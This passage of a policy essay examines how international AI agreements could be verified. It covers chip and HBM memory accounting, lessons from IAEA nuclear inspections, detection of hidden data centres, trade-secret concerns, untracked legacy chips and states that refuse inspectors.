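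False scrap records could hide a diversion here too, and so could salvage. If a plant removes working stacks from a failed chip and reuses them, they are counted twice, once as scrap and once in a finished chip, and the extra count can cover up a theft.

Serial numbers would let inspectors match each stack the memory maker shipped to a chip, a storeroom or a witnessed destruction, instead of comparing two large totals. A late delivery would then show up as a list of particular stacks that arrived the following week. The HBM2 standard already requires a machine-readable serial number, but the companies would have to record it at every step and share it.

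Even a rough balance could catch a large diversion. It would also make lying harder, because a packaging company that wanted to hide chips would need false scrap records or help from a memory maker. But if the same people controlled both sets of records, they could falsify them to match.

### What nuclear inspectors found, and missed

The closest model is the IAEA's system for checking that countries don't turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. Countries declare how much material they have and where it is. Inspectors then measure it, check the layout of the buildings and install cameras.

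The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a very good record at declared nuclear sites. Baker found no case of a country even trying to divert a significant quantity of material from a site under the agency's full safeguards. But the agency has repeatedly missed secret sites. It has investigated what turned out to be secret nuclear sites in four countries. It learned of those in Syria, North Korea and Iran mainly or entirely from intelligence agencies, and in Iraq its inspectors had special powers after the country's defeat in the Gulf War.

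The agency's powers grew after these failures. Its original agreements required 24 hours' notice before an inspection. Countries that accept its stronger rules, called the Additional Protocol, allow inspections with two hours' notice or less.

AI hardware should be easier to track from the factory than the items controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries. Belfield notes that each of those items has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. Chips can also have individual serial numbers.

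Finding hidden chips is probably harder. Uranium enrichment scatters distinctive particles that inspectors can detect from some distance, and Baker knows of no equivalent for AI. Heat and electricity use can reveal a large data centre, but a small one looks much like any other building, and a hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s. They cite one automated search that found every such site in its sample but missed all four smaller ones.

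*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* prioritises keeping track of chips over searching for data centres. It adds that several small sites may be able to train a model together, so finding the largest buildings wouldn't be enough.

Cost looks like less of an obstacle. The IAEA carried out about 2,900 inspections a year in 2019 and 2020, and Baker's report gives estimates of 100 to 1,000 large data centres. He expected direct inspection costs to be at most several times the IAEA's, and possibly lower. There are many more data centres now, so his estimate needs updating.

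### Trade secrets

A chip register would reveal which companies are expanding and where. Inspectors might also learn something about the models inside a data centre. Belfield recounts that American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s because they feared losing trade secrets. He would limit data-centre inspections to the largest sites and to randomly chosen chips or racks. Shavit would have inspectors work with digital fingerprints instead of the models themselves, and let owners remove storage drives before sending chips away.

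Both replies are reasonable for data centres, but neither covers memory. HBM makers keep their yields and their customers' orders secret, and a worldwide count of HBM stacks would expose both to whoever compiled it. Inspectors could keep the detailed figures to themselves and tell governments only whether the totals agreed. The companies would still have to trust the inspectors, and a leak to a competitor could be very expensive.

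### Chips and plants outside the register

Millions of chips would already be in use when a new register began. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They think researchers could trace many of the rest, which would leave about a million untraced. Knowing which company owns a chip also doesn't show which building it is in.

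Aarne and Petrie would begin with a census of chips based on chipmakers' sales records, and recall some older chips to add security hardware. They accept that a government could force companies to falsify their records. Shavit says older chips limit what his system can detect, but expects them to matter less as newer chips become faster. He is probably right in the long run, but a million untracked chips would be a serious gap for several years.

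The memory balance has the same problem. Chinese companies reportedly stockpiled 13 million stacks before the US controls took effect, and outsiders don't know how many they have used. The balance would also miss China's own production if its memory makers stayed out of the system. By AI Frontiers' best guess, those makers could supply enough memory for about 600,000 AI chips in 2026, which takes at least 4.8 million stacks at eight per chip. Even a tenth of those stacks would be nearly five times the gap in the example above.

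The locations of these Chinese plants are known, so the difficulty is getting access to them. A hidden plant would be harder to build, and other countries could watch for purchases of lithography machines and materials. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can make leading AI chips in a hidden plant today. Hidden plants could become a concern if dangerous models needed less computing power, because older, simpler chips would then be enough.

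Counting HBM would also miss chips that don't use it. Gaming processors use a different kind of memory, and some AI chips keep their data in memory on the processor itself. If inspectors mainly counted HBM, companies with something to hide would have a reason to switch to these chips. The draft treaty's notes say that large amounts of HBM identify an AI chip only for now, since designs will change.

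Aarne and Petrie would probably exempt gaming chips, because they expect inspectors and intelligence agencies to notice anyone who bought enough of them for a large data centre. Detection seems plausible for a major company but less so for a buyer who uses many small resellers. Counting processor dies and packaging as well as memory would cover designs without HBM, unless the register exempted those designs.

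### States that refuse inspectors

Any government can keep inspectors out. The Soviet Union's objections to inspections delayed arms control agreements during the Cold War, and the IAEA took about thirteen years after its founding to agree on standard inspection terms. Agreements can also break down later, as when Russia suspended its participation in New START, a nuclear arms treaty with the United States, after invading Ukraine.

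Baker suggests starting small. The strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones, and the American and Soviet governments allowed inspections of medium-range missiles before long-range ones. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) adds that states may be unwilling to sign an agreement unless they can check whether others are complying. But the nuclear powers negotiated after seeing what the weapons could do, and governments that consider the risks of AI speculative will have less reason to accept foreign inspectors.

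Access to chips is the main incentive in Belfield's proposal. He would withhold large quantities of advanced chips from countries that failed to meet agreed safety rules. He admits that this could seem to divide countries unfairly by whether they are allowed a technology, a complaint also made about nuclear treaties. He replies that US export controls already divide countries this way, and that his plan would at least give excluded countries a way to regain access. The offer would appeal less to China as its own chips improved, and Belfield thinks an agency of American allies without China is more likely.

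The agreement Scher and colleagues propose needs China's participation from the beginning, and they acknowledge that the political will for it doesn't exist. The draft treaty on the book's website suggests banning the production of any new AI chips as a last resort if monitoring failed. Governments would still need inspectors at the chip plants to check that production had stopped.
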